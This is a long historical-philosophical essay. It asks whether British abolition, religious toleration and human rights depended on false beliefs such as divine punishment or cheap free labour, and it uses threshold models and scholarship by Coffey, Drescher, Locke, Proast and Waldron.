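At adoption, correcting the false belief would have cut the number of supporters from 55 to 20, and the reform would have failed. Two generations later, the same correction would leave 75 supporters, so the reform no longer depends on the belief. Counting everyone whose support rests at least partly on the belief would miss this change, because that number falls only from 45 to 40. The number of supporters with no other reason falls from 35 to 10.

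The later figures don't show that the reform would eventually have passed without the belief. Many of the 75 may have found their independent reason for supporting the reform because they grew up under it and saw how it worked.

Now suppose that 30 of those 75 support the reform only while at least 80 people do. They may dislike standing out, or they may treat wide agreement as a sign that the reform is right. When the false belief is corrected, 10 people stop supporting the reform, which leaves 75. The 30 then stop too, which leaves 45. The reform loses its majority even though three quarters of the community had a reason to support it that didn't depend on the false belief.

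The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied processes of this kind. He imagined 100 people in a square, one of whom will riot unprompted, one who will join after one other person, one after two others, and so on up to 99. They all end up rioting. If we replace the person who needs one companion with somebody who needs two, the riot stops at a single rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical. In his model, the proportion rioting at each stage is the proportion whose thresholds the previous stage had already met:

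*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the proportion rioting at time *t*, and *F* gives the proportion of people whose threshold is at or below that level. To apply this to our community, we count the people who do not support the reform. There are 15 at first, 25 after the correction, and then 55. The result is as sensitive to small changes as Granovetter's. If only 5 of the 85 supporters had relied on the false belief alone, 80 would have remained and nobody else would have left. If 6 had, support would have fallen to 49.

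The table also assumes that people with two reasons would keep supporting the reform if they lost one. This is true in some of the examples philosophers use to study what it takes to hold a belief for a reason, but not in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a tabletop with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, which would stay up on either the four or the one. Some supporters are like that, but others may resemble Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer, whose faith in fortune-telling cards convinces him that a client accused of eight murders is innocent of the eighth. He later finds a complicated argument that proves it. But the crimes are so horrible, and he so badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found, that the argument alone could never have convinced him.

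Philosophers disagree about whether the lawyer's belief is justified. Marshall Swain's theory counts the argument among the lawyer's reasons, because it would have caused his belief if he had held that belief without the cards. This assumes that the belief would survive without the cards, but whether support would survive is what we want to find out about an advance. If the lawyer lost his faith in the cards, he would presumably decide that his client was guilty. A survey that asked people which arguments they accept could not distinguish him from someone for whom either reason would be enough. Studying people who have given up the false belief would be more informative.

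Other supporters may have no reason in mind. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but can't remember how they learned it. Similarly, many people have condemned slavery since childhood and have never needed an argument. My invented community doesn't include such people. Refuting a reason they never had would not change their minds, but they might have little to offer if an idealization required them to justify their view.

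### Where the independent ground came from

An independent ground may have developed from a false belief. Abolitionists of all persuasions appealed to humanity, and an unbeliever can make the same appeal today. But Coffey points out that this language owed much to liberal Protestant theologians, who pictured God as a philanthropist with goodwill toward everyone. If there is no such God, even the secular case against slavery developed partly from a false belief.

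We should first check whether the argument for the advance still works without the false belief. Wilberforce argued that slavery denied people what "a rational and immortal being" needs, including personal independence and a choice of occupation. If we remove "immortal", the argument still works, since a mortal being can also want to run her own life. But if someone objected to slavery only because it kept people from preparing for eternity, removing the belief in immortality would leave them with no objection.

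If the reasons for holding a moral view no longer include the false belief, the connection is only historical. The philosopher Kevin McCain gives an example in which Sally infers a second belief from a first, and then a third from the second. On his account, her third belief depends on the first but is not based on it. Similarly, a person may have learned to care about strangers from a false theology and now care about them because they can suffer.

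This history doesn't affect a procedure that takes people as they are and corrects their current errors. But a procedure based on what they would have valued if neither they nor their ancestors had ever made the mistake could lose the concern, which might never have developed without the theology. This second procedure also requires knowing what Europeans would have valued without Christianity. Historians can't tell us that, because they would have to imagine an enormous change and follow its effects for many centuries, which breaks most of Levy's rules.

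### Common errors

People often mistake a campaign's slogans for its causes. Campaigners choose slogans to suit an audience, as Stephen did when he presented abolition as war policy. One commenter on *Value evolution* recalls reading the American Prohibitionists, who argued that working men were drinking away their wages and health. The commenter found these arguments hollow and doubted that they had led anyone to give up alcohol. If so, refuting them would have changed few teetotallers' minds, though it might have swayed voters who took them seriously. The opposite error is to assume that a moral slogan must conceal an economic interest.

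Another mistake is to conclude that support depended on a belief just because the belief was enough to produce it. Fear of punishment may have been enough to make one parish sign a petition, while a sermon on mercy was enough in the next.

The fact that an advance was not inevitable does not show that it depended on a particular belief. A 2023 essay on HistPhil, a site about the history of philanthropy, reports that almost all current scholarship on abolitionism at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. It quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who credits the end of slavery to thinkers, writers, politicians, formerly enslaved activists and enslaved rebels. Abolition could have depended on all of these people without depending on a fear of hurricanes.

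Hindsight can instead lead us to underestimate how much an advance depended on a false belief. Levy cites evidence that people judge an outcome more probable once they know it happened, and that working through alternatives partly corrects this. Because we grew up after abolition, we may find it hard to believe that it ever depended on a mistake.

Finally, totals are a poor guide to what individuals think. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing one of his two nearly identical crowds as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. In our invented community, 55 of the 100 people do not support the reform after the correction, but 30 of those 55 still have a good reason for it. A historian who looked only at the total could make the same error as the newspapers and conclude that most people had never seen a good reason for the reform.

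## Testing the case of British abolition

In June 1783 a group of London Quakers petitioned Parliament, which took no action, against the slave trade. Four years later nine Quakers and three Anglicans met in a printing shop in the City of London and formed a committee to campaign against the trade. Parliament ended the British trade in 1807. By then, according to Coffey (2006), in *The abolition of the slave trade*, British ships had carried about three million captives to the Americas. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire, although most of the people covered by the Act had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

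Throughout these years campaigners warned that God would punish Britain for slavery. They also promised, especially in the 1820s, that free workers would produce more cheaply than enslaved ones. Many people now reject the belief behind the warning, and the promise was at best too simple. To judge how much either contributed to abolition, we need to know who relied on them and what else was working against slavery.

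### The warning of divine punishment

Granville Sharp was a government clerk who taught himself law to help Black people in Britain resist the owners who claimed them. In 1772 he found lawyers for James Somerset, and the judge, Lord Mansfield, ruled that Somerset's owner could not force him to go back to the colonies. Four years later, with Britain at war in America, Sharp published *The law of retribution*. He compared Old Testament predictions of national disaster with what followed, and concluded that God punishes nations in this life for oppressing the poor and the foreigner. He argued that enslaved Africans were both, and that the whole country shared the guilt because Parliament had encouraged the trade for nearly a century. He thought the war might be the start of the punishment. Without the threat of divine punishment, he could still have charged the nation with responsibility for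 a great wrong.

The historian Richard Rodriguez (2017) shows in *The Bible Against American Slavery* that Sharp chose this argument with an audience in mind. In 1772 Sharp told Anthony Benezet, a Quaker campaigner in Philadelphia, that his earlier tracts had relied mainly on English law, but that the new one would rely on Scripture because some recent writers claimed the Bible permitted slavery. He hoped to win over the bishops, who had seats in the House of Lords. Sharp had already spent years fighting slaveholders in court, so fear of retribution probably didn't first turn him against slavery, though he may well have felt it.

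Rodriguez thinks this fear drove abolitionists on both sides of the Atlantic. His evidence comes mostly from the campaigners' own books, sermons and speeches. These are a good guide to what campaigners believed, or thought would persuade people, but a poorer guide to what moved everyone else.

Many campaigners did use the argument. At Teston in Kent, a group of evangelicals around the clergyman James Ramsay decided that the slave trade was the empire's worst sin and that God had taken away the American colonies because of it. Peter Peckard, a liberal Anglican with a quite different theology, reminded his readers that the ancient city of Tyre had also grown rich by selling people, and that God had destroyed it. Coffey (2012) opens his study of fear and providence in the campaign with an engraving that celebrates the Act of 1807. In it, Britannia tramples on the emblems of slavery, with Justice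 and Religion beside her. Coffey has since pointed out that heaven's rays are shining on her. He takes the engraving to show a country that has made its peace with God, although it looks like a picture of national honour.

Wilberforce used the argument from divine punishment in 1807, in a published letter to his constituents. In a passage quoted in The Open University's *Wilberforce and slavery*, he calls on everyone who is "not perfectly sure that the Providence of God is but a fable" to help free the country of its guilt. He is addressing doubters as well as believers, and his reasoning resembles the case for buying insurance. If a reader thinks God's anger would harm Britain a thousand times as much as giving up the trade, abolition is worthwhile if it has more than one chance in a thousand of preventing the punishment. The argument would still apply to this reader if his confidence in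 divine punishment fell from 90 percent to 5 percent, and would fail only if he became almost certain that there would be no punishment.

The calculation assumes that God, if he intervenes, is angry with the slave traders. Some eighteenth-century Christians believed instead that God had used slavery to bring Africans within reach of the Gospel. A cautious person who believed this might fear ending the trade.

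The warning was also much older than the campaign. The Quaker Ralph Sandiford told slaveholders in 1730 that God had sent war and disease to nations that oppressed the poor, and in 1738 another Quaker, Benjamin Lay, predicted a day of vengeance. Philadelphia's Quakers officially renounced slaveholding in 1754, but few people outside their sect followed. Coffey describes in *Evangelicals, Slavery & the Slave Trade* how evangelicals in Britain and America went along with slavery in the mid-eighteenth century and changed their minds in the 1770s and 1780s. John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", found his faith in the 1750s while captain of a slave ship, but he did not speak out against the trade until three decades later.

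Anyone who believes that God punishes nations must decide which sin provoked him. In 1779 David Grant, a minister in Edinburgh, blamed Britain's defeats and falling trade on "national guilt". His listeners might have thought first of drunkenness or working on Sundays. Wilberforce himself founded a society to reform the nation's morals, including its sexual behaviour. It had the backing of the king and the Archbishop of Canterbury, and drew more upper-class support than abolition did. Many of the social conservatives who joined it did not want to end the slave trade. Fear of God could move people to act against slavery only if they already thought it a serious sin.

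### The promise of cheaper labour

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that slave labour seems to cost only the slaves' food and shelter but is the most expensive kind of labour in the end. He reasoned that people who can't own anything have no reason to do more work than violence can force out of them. Smith thought that owners kept slaves partly because they enjoyed dominating others, and that sugar was profitable enough for planters to afford the waste. Coffey recounts that Wilberforce met Smith in 1787 at a private discussion with the prime minister, William Pitt, and later studied Smith's book carefully.

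Smith's argument had little direct bearing on the Act of 1807, which freed nobody in the colonies. In that campaign abolitionists relied more on other appeals to self-interest. For instance, when defenders of the slave trade said that it trained sailors for the navy, Thomas Clarkson went through the ships' muster rolls and found that it killed sailors at a terrible rate. An MP who cared only about the navy could reach the right conclusion from this evidence without believing anything false.

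Arguments about free labour became much more important in the 1820s, when the campaign turned to slavery itself. James Cropper, a Quaker merchant in Liverpool, argued that import duties were protecting slave-grown sugar and that sugar from India would drive it out in a fair market. His opponents pointed out that he imported goods from India himself. Bell-Romero (2025) describes in *Those who wish to see the Slave System decline* how students and fellows at Cambridge disagreed about how best to create an empire of free labour and what freed people could expect afterwards.

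In *The Mighty Experiment*, the historian Seymour Drescher examines how politicians, colonial officials and scholars brought economics and other social sciences into this debate. In his account, scientific argument was meant to calm both sides and give them common ground. The title comes from Edward Stanley, the minister who introduced the emancipation bill in 1833. He called it a "mighty experiment", which doesn't suggest that the government was certain of the result.

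The terms of the Act suggest the same. Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation and made most of the people it freed keep working as apprentices. Some MPs would have insisted on compensation anyway, because they regarded enslaved people as lawful property. But if Parliament had been confident that planters would get more sugar for less money with free labour, it would have had less reason to pay them so much. The planters, who stood to gain the most if Smith was right, had fought emancipation for years.

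For most abolitionists, then, the promise of cheaper labour was a way to reassure other people. It might have decided the votes of less committed MPs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an MP will support emancipation if he expects it to cost the country no more than £30 million. He thinks it will cost £20 million if free labour succeeds and £70 million if it fails. If he is 90 percent confident of success, the expected cost is £25 million, so he votes in favour. If someone persuades him that the chance is only 50 percent, the expected cost rises to £45 million and he votes against. A committed abolitionist who would accept a cost of £80 million votes in favour either way.

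People meant different things by the promise, so it is hard to say exactly how wrong it was. Sugar output fell in several colonies after 1838, which disappointed planters who had hoped for larger crops. But a woman who left the cane fields to grow food for her family was not necessarily less productive. She may have given up work that she would never have chosen to do for the wages on offer. An owner's accounts would show the lost sugar, but they had always left out the hardship she went through to produce it.

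### Evidence, revolt, war and reputation

Other causes of abolition did not depend on either belief. The committee of 1787 sent Clarkson around the ports to interview sailors and collect documents. The public learned of the *Zong*, a slave ship whose captain had thrown about 130 captives overboard so that the owners could claim insurance on them. The Cowper and Newton Museum's *Two Curates, Two Baptists, and a Poet* notes that Newton eventually published an account of what he had seen and gave testimony. Being a clergyman did not make his evidence less accurate.

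Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade in 1792. In 1833 it received more than 5,000 against slavery, with over a million signatures. Coffey cites an estimate that 90 percent of English Methodists signed petitions in the early 1830s. In the early 1790s, as many as 400,000 people stopped buying sugar and rum from the slave plantations.

Historians disagree about what moved these people. Coffey objects to a claim that abolitionists placed their hope in human empathy rather than sacred texts. He asks why campaigners gave religious argument so much space if it did not stir people. Sharp's letter to Benezet suggests they did so partly because they had to answer opponents who quoted the Bible. Still, Coffey is right that many people would not have seen empathy and scripture as alternatives. The Methodist preacher Samuel Bradburn was horrified to realize that by eating sugar he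 had been an accessory to other people's torture. He asked God to pardon him and hoped that giving it up would make some amends. Bradburn's feelings were thoroughly religious, but they started from a true belief about where his sugar came from, and he was not trying to save Britain from a disaster.

Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain. Major revolts broke out in Barbados in 1816, Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica at the end of 1831. The Jamaican revolt, led by the Baptist preacher Sam Sharpe, involved tens of thousands of people. The colonists' brutality in suppressing it shocked many in Britain less than two years before Parliament voted for emancipation. Many of the rebels had heard a false rumour that the king had already freed them and that the planters were hiding the news. The rumour helps explain when they rose, but they had reason to want their freedom without it.

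The war with France was the most important factor in 1806. The House of Commons had voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords let the measure lapse, and fear of revolution made reform harder for more than a decade. After Pitt died, Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox, both opponents of the trade, led a new government. James Stephen's war measure, which banned British merchants from supplying captives to foreign colonies, passed and prepared the way for the full Act a year later. The historian Roger Anstey called this a rare case of humanitarianism disguised as power politics. Stephen feared God, but MPs did not have to share that fear to vote for his bill.

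In *Moral Capital*, Brown argues that defeat in America gave Britons another motive for abolition, which was to restore their reputation as a people who loved liberty. Antislavery feeling had existed for years without producing a movement, but the American Revolution led people on both sides of the Atlantic to ask what power they could justly hold over others. Walvin, in *Slavery, the Slave Trade and the Churches*, agrees about the timing. American Quakers had kept fairly quiet during the war, when criticism might have looked like treason, but that changed quickly once Britain had lost.

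Brown's explanation is hard to separate from the religious one, because the same defeat could look like a humiliation to one person, a punishment to another, and both to the evangelicals at Teston. But the two explanations differ in practice, because someone who stops believing that God punishes nations can still feel ashamed of his country.

### Whether slavery had stopped paying

All of this would matter less if Parliament had abolished slavery because it was no longer profitable. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, made that case in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). *Selling Human Beings Like China* summarizes his view as being that profits from slavery set off the industrial revolution, and that Britain gave slavery up only when those profits had gone. Williams called the abolitionists "a brilliant band" but criticized the legend of Wilberforce,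 who he thought knew all about conditions in the hold of a slave ship but ignored those at the bottom of a mineshaft. If Williams was right about the causes, correcting the campaigners' beliefs would have changed their speeches but had little effect on whether Britain abolished slavery.

Drescher replies that slavery was not failing. In an earlier book, *Econocide* (1977), he argued that the West Indies' share of British trade was growing when Parliament ended the slave trade, and that the decline came afterwards. Walvin, in *Abolishing the slave trade*, also notes that the British dominated the shipping of Africans until 1807. In the late eighteenth century they carried almost 40,000 people a year, which is hard to explain if merchants had lost interest in the business.

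Britain then spent heavily to stop other countries from continuing the slave trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the sixty-year effort cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year and killed about 5,000 Britons. Any such estimate of the cost depends on guesses about what trade and prices would otherwise have been, but even half that amount would be hard to explain as self-interest. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the effort's religious supporters wanted above all to cleanse their own society of corruption, and they don't attribute the effort to a general love of humanity.

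Drescher has the stronger argument about 1807. Williams's view is more plausible for 1833, when sugar prices had fallen and many planters were in debt. Even then, a loss of profit would more easily explain why the planters had become weaker than why a million people signed petitions. History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* similarly objects that Williams overlooked deep changes in British culture. David Brion Davis, a leading historian of slavery, offered a more modest economic explanation. He suggested that the contrast between slave and free labour appealed to people partly because it made British factories look good, whether or not the campaigners intended that.

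### How religion also delayed abolition

Religious beliefs could also keep people out of the movement. In 1808 the Methodist missionary Joshua Marsden watched enslaved men, women and children rake salt on the beaches of Bermuda from dawn to dusk. He called slavery "the abomination of God", but his long autobiography about saving souls contains only seven sentences against it. According to Ben Wright's *Bonds of Salvation*, Marsden never signed a petition or joined an antislavery society.

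Wright argues that Marsden was neither a hypocrite nor indifferent. Like most white American Christians who disliked slavery, he believed that converting the world would soon end such evils, and that politics would only get in the way. Wright calls these people conversionists. Most of the early abolitionists came from a much smaller group, who thought that the nation had to purify itself of slavery before it could convert anyone. The large American churches had another reason to avoid the subject, because they were building national organizations at the time and needed slaveholders to stay in them. By 1845 the quarrel over slavery had split the three largest Protestant denominations.

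British evangelicals were just as eager to make converts, but this brought them into conflict with the planters. Colonists in the Caribbean harassed missionaries, made enslaved people carry passes to attend chapel and often forced them to work on Sundays. In 1819 Wilberforce told a missionary meeting that his greatest objection to the slave trade was that it closed three thousand miles of African coast to the Gospel. He had argued differently in Parliament, and he probably chose this objection to suit his audience.

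Sharp had used the idea of collective guilt to make people who had never seen a slave feel responsible for slavery, but the minister Edward Beecher later used it to excuse some slaveholders. In 1845 the main American missionary board debated whether its churches among the Cherokee and Choctaw should admit people who owned slaves. *No Ordinary Sin* (2010) recounts that Beecher proposed the concept of "organic sin", which allowed him to call slavery sinful without calling every slaveholder a sinner.

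American revivalists did build a large abolitionist movement in the 1830s. The American Anti-Slavery Society and its affiliates grew to about 160,000 members. In *American Abolitionism and Religion*, Wyatt-Brown compares joining the movement to a religious conversion. People admitted that they had sinned by supporting slavery, repented, and promised to treat everyone as equal before God. He thinks that hope of human improvement inspired them more than the older theology of doom. Rodriguez finds warnings of divine retribution from the Revolution to Abraham Lincoln's second inaugural address, in which Lincoln wondered whether God had sent the Civil War as punishment for slavery. These findings are compatible, because people may have joined in hope while their leaders kept warning of retribution.

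If Wyatt-Brown is right, evangelical abolitionism could attract a great many people without depending mainly on the fear of national punishment. This does not show that the British campaign of 1787 could have done the same. By 1833 the Americans could see from Britain's example that abolition was possible. They also faced a harder task, because slaveholders in the American South had votes and seats in Congress, and it took a war to defeat them.

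### Whether abolition had to happen

William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was contingent and could easily not have happened. Slavery existed in most large societies for thousands of years, and almost nobody organized to abolish it altogether before a small group of Quakers did. Economic growth did not make slavery impossible either, since industrial states such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used forced labour on a huge scale. In his recent Reith Lectures, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman similarly credits the early abolitionists, "a small band of renegades", with starting a moral revolution. The Jubilee Centre's *Hopeful Witness in an Age of Pessimism* quotes him approvingly.

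Many historians would partly agree with them. Davis thought that New World slavery could not have fallen without abolitionist movements, and Coffey quotes a description of the events of 1806 and 1807 as an "unpredictable and fortuitous conjuncture" of political and economic circumstances. If Pitt had lived longer, or if France had made peace, Stephen might have had to wait for another opportunity.

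The end of the slave trade looks less contingent when we include other countries, because Britain, Denmark and the United States all turned against the trade within a few years of one another. Denmark had already decreed an end to its own trade when the United States Congress passed its law on 2 March 1807, three weeks before the House of Commons acted. *Ending the Slave Trade* (2010) reports that American antislavery activists fought no great battle for the law and that most Southern planters were happy to see imports stop.

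But slavery itself grew in the United States for another half-century after imports became illegal. So the American example is some evidence that Britain would have ended its slave trade eventually, but much weaker evidence that it would have freed the people already in its colonies. Not every emancipation depended on British reformers. The people of Saint-Domingue, a French colony, freed themselves by revolution and founded Haiti in 1804. If the London committee had never met, there might have been several more successful revolutions like Haiti's, and several more revolts that failed.

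### How much depended on each belief

A fair test of the belief in divine punishment changes as little else as possible. Suppose that British Christians in 1787 had believed everything they did except that God punishes nations in this life. They would still have had the teaching that God made all people of one blood, the command to treat others as they wished to be treated, and the evidence from the slave ships. The judgment that slavery was wrong did not depend on fear of punishment. Sharp and Stephen had both condemned slavery on other grounds, and generations of believers had feared God's judgment without condemning slavery.

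Wilberforce brought the question to Parliament repeatedly for almost twenty years and lost nearly every time. Anstey thought that belief in a God who punishes nations was "a spur to incessant activity" for men like Wilberforce, and their diaries and letters support this. Without that belief, they would probably have had less energy and fewer allies, and might not have been ready when the opportunity came in 1806. So the date of the 1807 Act probably depended on the belief to some degree. At the rate of the late eighteenth century, a five-year delay would have meant nearly 200,000 more captives. It is much less likely that, without the belief, Britain would never have ended the trade.

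The belief still moved Wilberforce in 1818, as his diary shows, but it mattered less by 1833. By then Methodists and Baptists were angry at the planters for how they treated missionaries and their congregations, and this grievance didn't depend on the belief. The revolt in Jamaica had also shown how dangerous it was to delay emancipation.

Abolition depended less on the promise that free labour would be cheap, which contributed almost nothing to the Act of 1807. In 1833 the promise helped to reassure MPs who disliked slavery but feared ruining the colonies. Without it, they might have demanded a longer apprenticeship or a larger payment to the owners, or delayed the decision for a few years. The many people who petitioned Parliament were not asking for cheaper labour. Few of them owned plantations, and those who had given up sugar forty years earlier had done so without any promise that it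 would become cheaper.

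## Testing the cases of toleration, human rights, votes for women and gay rights

British abolition would probably have come without either of the mistaken beliefs we tested, though perhaps later. We can't tell from one case whether that is usual, so we ask the same questions about four other expansions of rights. Supporters of toleration relied on a claim about what force can do to a mind, supporters of human rights on a religious claim about who made us, supporters of votes for women on a forecast about how women would vote, and supporters of gay rights on a biological claim about sexual orientation. None of these has turned out to be simply false, so it is less obvious how to correct them.

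### Toleration

In the 1680s most European governments punished people for worshipping in the wrong way. John Locke, an English philosopher then living in exile in Holland, thought governments had no business doing this. His *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) limits government to what he calls civil interests, such as life, liberty, health and possessions, and gives three reasons why it should not try to save souls.

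Locke's first argument against religious coercion is that nobody has given rulers the job of saving souls. God has not given it to them, and people can't give it by consent, because no one can believe something merely because a ruler prescribes it. His second argument is that rulers have only force to work with, while true religion consists in inward persuasion. Prison and fines can make a man attend church, but only "light and evidence" can change his opinion. His third argument is that even if force could change minds, it would not get more people to heaven. Rulers disagree about religion and at most one of them is right, so if people adopted their rulers' beliefs, most would be damned because of where they were born.

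The second reason is the doubtful one. In 1690 an Oxford clergyman, Jonas Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd*, granted that force can't convince anyone but said that it can make people listen. Most people, he said, get their religion from their upbringing, admiration for somebody, or hope of worldly advantage. They grow fond of it because it is theirs, study only their own side of the controversy, and get angry with anyone who asks them to look at the other. If gentle requests fail, a government can "lay Thorns and Briars" in their way until they consider whether they are mistaken. Proast concluded that force used this way brings people to the truth "indirectly and at a distance".

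Proast agreed with Locke that maiming, starving or killing people to make them Christians was absurd, and added that it usually backfired, because both victims and spectators came to detest the religion behind it. He wanted penalties just heavy enough to make a reasonable person weigh the arguments, though he declined to say how heavy that was. In *A Second Letter Concerning Toleration*, Locke answered that Proast had conceded the main question by rejecting severe persecution. He also pointed out that the penalties would fall on the wrong people, since they would punish dissenters who had thought hard about religion and spare conformists who had never thought about it.

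That is a good objection to Proast's scheme, but it doesn't show that force can't produce belief. Elizabeth I's government fined people for staying away from the parish church, at first a shilling a time and later a ruinous £20 a month. Many conformed without meaning it, but most of their grandchildren were sincere Protestants. Spain had less success with the Muslims it forced into baptism in the early sixteenth century. Many families kept their faith in secret, and a century later the crown gave up and expelled them. So Locke was right that a fine can't directly change an adult's mind, but a government that also controls the pulpits, schools and printing presses can sometimes change what a population believes within two or three generations.

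Jeremy Waldron's *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988) asks whether Locke's argument could dissuade someone from persecuting people today, and judges it "inadequate and unconvincing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke’s Political Philosophy* explains that Waldron thinks Locke shows at most that persecution is a poor way to convert people. A ruler who persecutes to keep the peace can ignore the argument, and Waldron agrees with Proast that force can work indirectly.

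Several scholars have tried to defend Locke. Bou-Habib (2003), in *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution*, proposes that Locke's main concern was sincerity. On this reading, God wants people to inquire sincerely, and someone who inquires only to avoid a fine does not. Proast had anticipated something like this, saying that God himself afflicts people to drive them to obedience and still accepts it. *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* (2015) recounts Locke's point that persecution makes its victims distrustful and hostile, and so less likely to convert. This claim is weaker than "force cannot produce belief", but closer to the truth.

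Locke's third reason holds up best, at least in the version that the political theorist Alex Tuckness draws from the later letters. If God commands every ruler to use force for the true religion, and ten rulers with ten different religions all obey, at least nine of them will be forcing people into error. Proast replied that the command covers only the religion that is actually true, not whatever a ruler thinks is true. But a ruler has to go by his own judgment, and he will feel just as sure if his religion is false.

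Toleration in England did not depend much on Locke's book. Parliament passed the Toleration Act, which let most Protestant dissenters worship freely, in May 1689, and the English translation of the *Letter* came out that autumn. The idea that belief can't be forced was also far older. The Christian writer Lactantius used it against Roman persecutors in the early fourth century, and Thomas Jefferson used it again in the statute for religious freedom that Virginia passed in 1786. Jefferson wrote that punishing people for their opinions produces only "habits of hypocrisy and meanness", but he also wrote that rulers are fallible and have imposed false religions on most of the world. If the legislators had read Proast and dropped the argument that belief can't be forced, they would still have had the argument that rulers are fallible.

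Locke himself had other arguments for toleration. Goldie (2010), in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, considers the separation of church and state his overriding argument. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, thinks Waldron badly misreads Locke as siding with the persecutors' interests. In a chapter on the quarrel with Proast, Tate adds that Locke eventually gave up the argument that persecution is irrational but still had plenty to say for toleration. Locke went on to write hundreds more pages. If Tate is right, Locke himself dropped the premise and kept his commitment to toleration.

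People who favour religious freedom today would be unlikely to give it up on learning that persecution sometimes works. If anything, persecution would alarm them more. Correcting Locke's errors would also extend toleration to atheists. He excluded them because he thought that promises and oaths meant nothing to people who did not fear God, but some atheists evidently keep their promises.

### Human rights

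Locke's case for basic rights depends more heavily on God. In the *Second Treatise*, he says that human beings are all "the Workmanship of one Omnipotent, and infinitely wise maker". They are therefore God's property, made to last as long as God pleases. On this view, killing another person or oneself is wrong because it destroys what belongs to God.

Nobody can check this premise as we might check Proast's claim about force, and many people still believe it. If it is false, the argument from ownership fails, and so does Locke's ban on suicide, which depends on it. But Locke gives another reason in the same passage that looks independent of ownership. He says that human beings have similar faculties, so we can't suppose that some of them exist for the use of others, as he thought animals exist for ours.

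Waldron doubts that it is one. In a later book, *God, Locke, and Equality*, he distinguishes equality as a policy, such as equal incomes, from the "basic equality" that underlies it, the idea that human beings are fundamentally one another's equals. He complains that modern philosophers constantly rely on basic equality but hardly ever defend it. The hard part of defending it is explaining why the things all people have in common matter so much that differences in intelligence, strength or virtue don't make some people count for more.

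In *God, Locke and Equality*, a review of the book, Nuovo explains how Waldron thinks Locke managed this. Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* denies that nature draws sharp lines between species, so he couldn't simply say that all humans belong to the same one. But he could say that almost everyone can think abstractly. Some people do it much better than others, but anyone who can do it at all can work out that God exists and has given them duties, so a modest amount of reason is enough to make someone an equal. Without God, we would need some other explanation of why everyone above the threshold has the same status.

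Nuovo finds a secular basis for equality in the American philosopher John Rawls, who based it on two capacities, to form a plan for one's life and to have a sense of justice. Waldron objects that nothing beyond these capacities gives them a point. Nuovo answers that a plan of life regulated by justice already has a point, and that Rawls's account is simpler because it doesn't need God. He also doubts that Locke would have recognized the argument Waldron makes on his behalf, since Locke believed the Bible had settled that all people are one kind.

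Nuovo seems right that a life can have a purpose that doesn't come from God. But his answer leaves part of Waldron's question open, because people also differ in how well they plan and how justly they act. Babies and people with severe brain damage can do neither, and they also fail Locke's test of abstract thought. If we say instead that people matter because they can suffer, then babies count, but so do pigs. A particular right, such as the right not to be tortured, is easier to justify independently than the claim that everyone has exactly the same worth.

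Waldron concludes that it isn't clear we can defend basic equality without religion, but that earlier generations' reliance on religion doesn't prove we must rely on it too. According to a review in Commonweal, his more recent work tries to avoid requiring faith but makes the secular case look so difficult that it nearly requires faith anyway.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) left the same disagreement unresolved. The draft of Article 1 said that human beings "are endowed by nature with reason and conscience". The United Nations' *Recapitulation of amendments to article 1 of the draft Declaration* (1948) records that Brazil wanted the sentence to begin "Created in the image and likeness of God". Countries including India, China and the Soviet Union objected, and Brazil withdrew the amendment before a vote. Belgium, by contrast, proposed cutting the words "by nature". That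 change passed by 29 votes to four, with nine abstentions, according to Columbia University's *Article 1*.

Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, supported the cut as the best way to avoid theological arguments. He then tried to remove the mention of reason and conscience as well, but Charles Malik of Lebanon insisted the article should say what distinguishes people from animals. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Pavlov, said the article could mention both without saying who had supplied them. Chang and Malik had both trained as philosophers, and Roth, in *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik*, thinks their differences made for fruitful discussions.

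The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the best-known description of this kind of agreement. In *Man and the State* (1951), quoted in the Catholic Herald, he recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had drawn up a list of rights and said, "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why." He was describing a group that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had consulted in 1947. The story has since grown into the idea that a committee of philosophers had discovered universal principles, which *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, by the anthropologist Mark Goodale, traces to a 1949 UNESCO volume with a preface by Maritain. The historian Samuel Moyn, in *On the champions of human rights*, says that Maritain was not directly involved in making the Declaration, and Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos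 redactores nucleares*, describes his formal part as slight. The votes on Article 1 are therefore better evidence than his anecdote, and they support much the same conclusion.

An agreement like this doesn't depend on any single foundation, but it could still be fragile. Suppose 40 delegates support a right for four reasons, ten for each, no two of which can both be true. At least three of the reasons must then be false, so if no delegate has a second reason, correcting everybody's errors leaves at most ten supporters. The real delegates probably did have a second reason. They met three years after a war in which governments had murdered millions of their own subjects, and a Catholic and a communist could both think that this must never happen again, whatever they thought about God.

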